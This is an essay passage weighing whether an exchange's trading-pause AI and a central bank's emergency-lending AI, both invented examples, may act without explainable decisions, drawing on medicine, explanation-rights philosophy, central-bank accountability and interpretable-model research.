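An audit can show that a system does good on average, but somebody must still decide whether that is enough to let it act. The answer may differ between two invented systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain. The exchange's pause system stops trading in single shares for up to 90 seconds, about four times a week. A central bank's system acts about once a decade, in a banking crisis, when it decides within minutes which banks will receive emergency loans and lends them billions of pounds.

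### The case for permission

Supporters can state their case in three premises and a conclusion:

1. An authority may intervene, within the law, if it has good evidence that the intervention does more good than any available alternative.
2. Tests of outcomes can provide that evidence even if nobody knows why the system makes each decision.
3. Some illegible systems will pass such tests.
4. An authority may therefore use those systems without explaining their decisions.

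Medicine provides the usual support for the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to steady patients' moods without being sure why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019, holding that where doctors do not understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients (cited in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*).

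A convincing theory can also be wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Similarly, an exchange that has a sensible reason for its halt threshold but has never tested the threshold may know less about whether its halts help than an exchange that has two years of trial results for a system it cannot explain.

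Refusing permission can also harm people. Suppose again that an unreadable system prevents 50 harmful falls a year and a simple formula prevents 45. If the exchange chooses the formula, investors who sell during the other five falls lose money as a result, though they will never know it. In a share market, much of their loss is a gain to the buyers, who get the shares at a lower price. When a sound bank fails in a panic, far less of the loss is a gain to anyone else. Refusal could therefore do more harm in the case of the lending system, which is also harder to test.

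Supporters add that people often explain their decisions badly, as with the 60 percent threshold for cancelling trades in May 2010 and the £7 billion demanded of Lloyds. They argue that it would be unfair to hold a machine to a standard that officials rarely meet. But the High Court expected a reason for the £7 billion, so it noticed that the figure lacked one, and it could question the people involved.

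### How far the medical comparison goes

Patients can usually refuse a drug, whereas the pension fund could not refuse the pause. This difference is not decisive, because governments impose some health measures without individual consent, such as adding fluoride to tap water. But people can hold politicians to account for those measures, so the comparison still leaves open the question of who may decide for others.

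Medicine also relies on repeated trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, so a promising idea is weak evidence that a drug works. The exchange could run similar trials of its pause system, but crises are too rare for the central bank to do the same.

Finally, traders, unlike molecules, can react to being studied. They may start selling ahead of the pauses they expect, so the results of a trial can go out of date. Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, points out that much of finance depends on predicting what other people will predict, so small errors in an AI system can have outsized effects on markets. Antibiotics are a partial exception in medicine because bacteria evolve resistance, and doctors respond by monitoring the drugs and replacing them. An exchange could monitor and replace its system in the same way, but traders adapt much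 faster than bacteria.

The argument has limits even in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. Both invented systems act autonomously, so the comparison with medicine gives the pause system some support, if the exchange keeps testing it, and the lending system very little.

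### Reasons that the losers can contest

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. In one example, teachers in Washington, D.C., lost their jobs partly because of a scoring model that nobody could explain to them. The right to explanation applies when the stakes are high and people cannot avoid the institution that has power over them.

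Vredenburgh thinks the right to an explanation usually requires only a plain account of the rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help for those who need it. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm treated yearly income as if people had earned it evenly across the year, so the government sent false debt notices to many people with irregular work. Once the method was public, recipients could contest the notices without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own cases.

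The exchange could meet this standard for its pause system by telling the pension fund the system's goal and limits, and that the system usually acts after falls of more than 6 percent when bids are scarce. The fund could plan around that, and $67,500 is a small sum to most pension funds.

The lending system is harder to judge because Vredenburgh treats benefits differently from entitlements. When the stakes are high and a decision concerns an entitlement, the right rules out a procedure whose requirements people have no chance to understand. If the central bank has promised to lend to any solvent bank with good collateral, a bank that qualifies but gets nothing is denied a loan it was owed. If all such lending is discretionary, a loan is closer to a benefit, and a more abstract explanation may be enough. Central banks have been moving from discretion towards published conditions, which strengthens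 the objection. Vredenburgh is concerned with people, not banks, but when a bank is refused a loan, its staff could lose their jobs and its customers their savings.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) give the best reply in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. An auditor checking the pause system for favouritism, for example, would learn more from replaying decisions with the firms' names swapped. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjust decision, but think such cases are too rare to justify a right to one. A refused emergency loan could be such a case, because an auditor cannot find a pattern in a single refusal.

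Perhaps the losers need a justification instead of an explanation. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct matters more than seeing how an algorithm reached it. The exchange could defend the pause at 10:41 by pointing out that there was no news and that bids were disappearing, without claiming that the network had relied on either fact. But the same defence might have applied to the similar fall a week earlier, when the system did nothing. If so, the trading firm could not tell from that defence whether the exchange had treated like cases alike.

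In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. Pamuk also warns against telling people only what would have changed a decision. If the central bank said that holding 1 percent more cash would have secured the loan, every bank would feel bound to hold more cash on the authority of a system nobody could question.

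### No warning of where it will fail

A good record does not show where a system will go wrong. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models, but ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care could have denied it to patients whose survival depended on it. More tests on the same data would have supported the mistaken ranking, whereas a readable model let doctors see the error and correct it.

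The pause system could make a similar mistake. Suppose large banks' shares usually recovered quickly in its training data because central banks had stepped in. The system might learn to leave falls in bank shares alone, and then do nothing in a crisis when central banks do not intervene. Buijsman notes that people often discover such errors only through extensive testing, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Even a long record without errors might not rule out rare but severe failures.

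Supporters can reply that readable rules also fail unexpectedly. The rule for price bands was public, but the exchanges corrected its flaw only after the halts of August 2015. Limits on damage protect against mistakes by both readable rules and systems that can't be explained. This is a good reply for the pause system, because a 90-second maximum and a tested reopening procedure would prevent many of the worst outcomes. It is a poor reply for the lending system, because a cap low enough to make its mistakes harmless would probably also make its loans too small to stop a run.

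### May an unelected body hand over the choice?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a democracy should give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), he argues that legislators must give a central bank a clear objective and be able to monitor whether it succeeds. He also argues that the bank should explain its choices so that others can challenge them, and set out its emergency plans in advance. It may delay disclosure if early openness would do harm.

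In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), Tucker says that expertise alone cannot justify handing a decision to officials, because experts could advise politicians instead. By the same reasoning, if an AI system understood crises better than any official, that would justify using it as an adviser but not giving it the power to lend. Deciding which banks survive can also be a big choice about who gains and who loses, and Tucker thinks the public does not want independent agencies to make such choices.

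Part of Tucker's argument supports the other side, though. Tucker doubts that legislators could explain the formulas that some economists would use to set interest rates, but expects they could explain why low inflation is good. On this view, the law should set the objective and leave the method to the central bank. Legislators could likewise approve the goal of fewer trades at prices that soon reverse without understanding the network used to pursue it, and the exchange could report progress every month. The lending system's goal of preventing needless bank failures is much harder to monitor, since nobody knows which banks would have survived without a loan.

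Legal and political writers also demand openness. Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, according to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out that public law requires central banks' actions to be well-motivated and proportional, and that the banks remain responsible when they rely heavily on AI.

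Central bankers are cautious in practice. James Benford of the Bank of England set out seven requirements for its models in *TRUSTED AI* (2024), including that they be "Understood". The Bank for International Settlements has warned against letting AI take over important decisions such as setting interest rates, according to National Technology News' *BIS warns of AI overreach in decision delegation*. In a 2025 OMFIF survey, 61 percent of central banks said that AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way.

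### Does illegibility buy anything?

These arguments assume that the unreadable system does something a readable one cannot. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is often false. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) compares COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending, with three simple rules based on age and past crimes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but the three rules predict equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

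Rudin and colleagues explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) why this may happen. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a simple one is then likely to be among them. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the stronger claim that very simple models match black boxes on most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Share prices are noisy, but an order book is a rapid sequence of events, and a table of a few summary figures may leave out what matters. Rudin's own examples come mainly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, and Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box.

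The evidence from finance is mixed on whether complex models outperform simpler ones. The best simple rule had a better overall score than the learned one in both Nasdaq's simulation and the Hyperliquid replay, although Nasdaq's network protected prices better. However, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu found in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020) that neural networks predicted US share returns better than simpler regressions did.

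Two studies of banking crises, a subject closer to a central bank's work, had conflicting results. Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz (2019), in *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?*, found that machine learning fitted past crises very well but predicted new ones less accurately than logistic regression, a standard method that is fairly easy to interpret. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues (2020), in a Bank of England working paper covering 17 countries since 1870, found that most of their machine learning models beat logistic regression. None of these studies tested a system that decides when to pause trading or whom to lend to, and good forecasts do not guarantee good interventions.

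A system that cannot be explained may also be harder to game, an argument the SEC accepted for Nasdaq's order type. But an exchange could get much of the same protection by using a readable formula that it shows to the regulator and keeps secret from traders. It could still publish its reasons later.

Rudin's objection therefore applies to the first premise of the case for permission, because an unreadable system has to do more good than the available alternatives. The exchange should have to build the best readable system it can and test both. If the readable system does as well, the unreadable one has no advantage to weigh against the other objections. If the readable system prevents five fewer falls a year, the exchange at least knows how much protection it would give up to be able to explain its interventions.

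### Permission with conditions

An authority could allow only acts that are bounded and reversible. A 90-second pause nearly qualifies, although trades missed during it cannot be recovered. A loan is reversible if the bank repays it, but a refusal is not, because the bank may fail that afternoon. The central bank could reduce this danger by letting the system add to a published minimum but never subtract from it. If the published rule entitles a bank to £5 billion against its collateral and the system may add up to £2 billion, the worst unexplained decision is a bad loan of £2 billion or a refusal to lend that extra amount.

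Traders can choose whether to use an order type, but a trading pause affects everyone who trades the share. Companies could choose whether the system covers their shares, and investors could avoid the shares it covers. Banks could also choose to join a lending scheme, but they would do so without the consent of taxpayers and depositors. Even people who consent may still be owed an explanation. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) argues that informed consent is a continuing relationship of trust, which implies a right to an explanation afterwards.

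Compensation for losers is hard to calculate, even if it seems fair. Paying the pension fund because the system acted too late would mean paying for every fall that the system failed to stop. Nobody knows what the trading firm lost, if anything. The exchange could pay a flat sum for every unfilled order, but traders would then place orders in falling shares to collect it. Compensation matters less when a system acts often, because an investor who loses from one pause may gain from the next. A failed bank cannot benefit from later interventions, but promising to compensate its shareholders would create moral hazard.

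A fixed term suits the pause system. Two and a half years would allow a useful trial, and the regulator could then renew or withdraw permission. For the lending system, the term could easily expire before the system produces any evidence. If the chance of a crisis is 10 percent a year, a five-year permission has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of ending before the system has acted.

Buijsman would use opaque AI only to support people who can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) also want to keep people involved. They would make named managers responsible and sometimes add independent AI review committees. But people do not always use advice well. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time alone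 and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In a study of 181 recruiters by Dell'Acqua, those given a more accurate system put in less effort and made worse choices than those given a less accurate one. An official might likewise ignore good advice, or accept bad advice and invent reasons afterwards.

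| Position | Pausing single shares | Emergency lending |
|---|---|---|
| Proven average benefit is enough | Yes, after a good trial | No, since it acts too rarely to test |
| Losers must be able to contest the rules | Yes, with a general account of the system | No, if qualifying banks are entitled to loans |
| Legislators must be able to monitor the goal | Yes | Doubtful |
| A readable rival must do worse | Depends on the test | Depends on simulations |
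| Bounded and reversible acts only | Yes, nearly | Only on top of a published minimum |
| Opt-in only | Only if companies can choose | No, since taxpayers cannot |
| Compensation for losers | Possible but crude | No |
| Fixed term | Yes | Of little use |
| Advice only | No, since people are too slow | Yes, if officials have hours to decide |

Most positions favor the pause system over the lending system, but limiting AI to advice suits the lending system better. Nobody can study a recommendation in time to stop a fall that lasts two minutes, whereas officials who have a weekend to save a bank can question the advice and find reasons of their own. If a run takes only minutes, they lose that chance, and the case for letting the lending system act alone becomes stronger. Even then, the central bank could instead use a triggered facility with published terms, and the lending system would have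 to do better than that facility in a crisis that neither had faced before.
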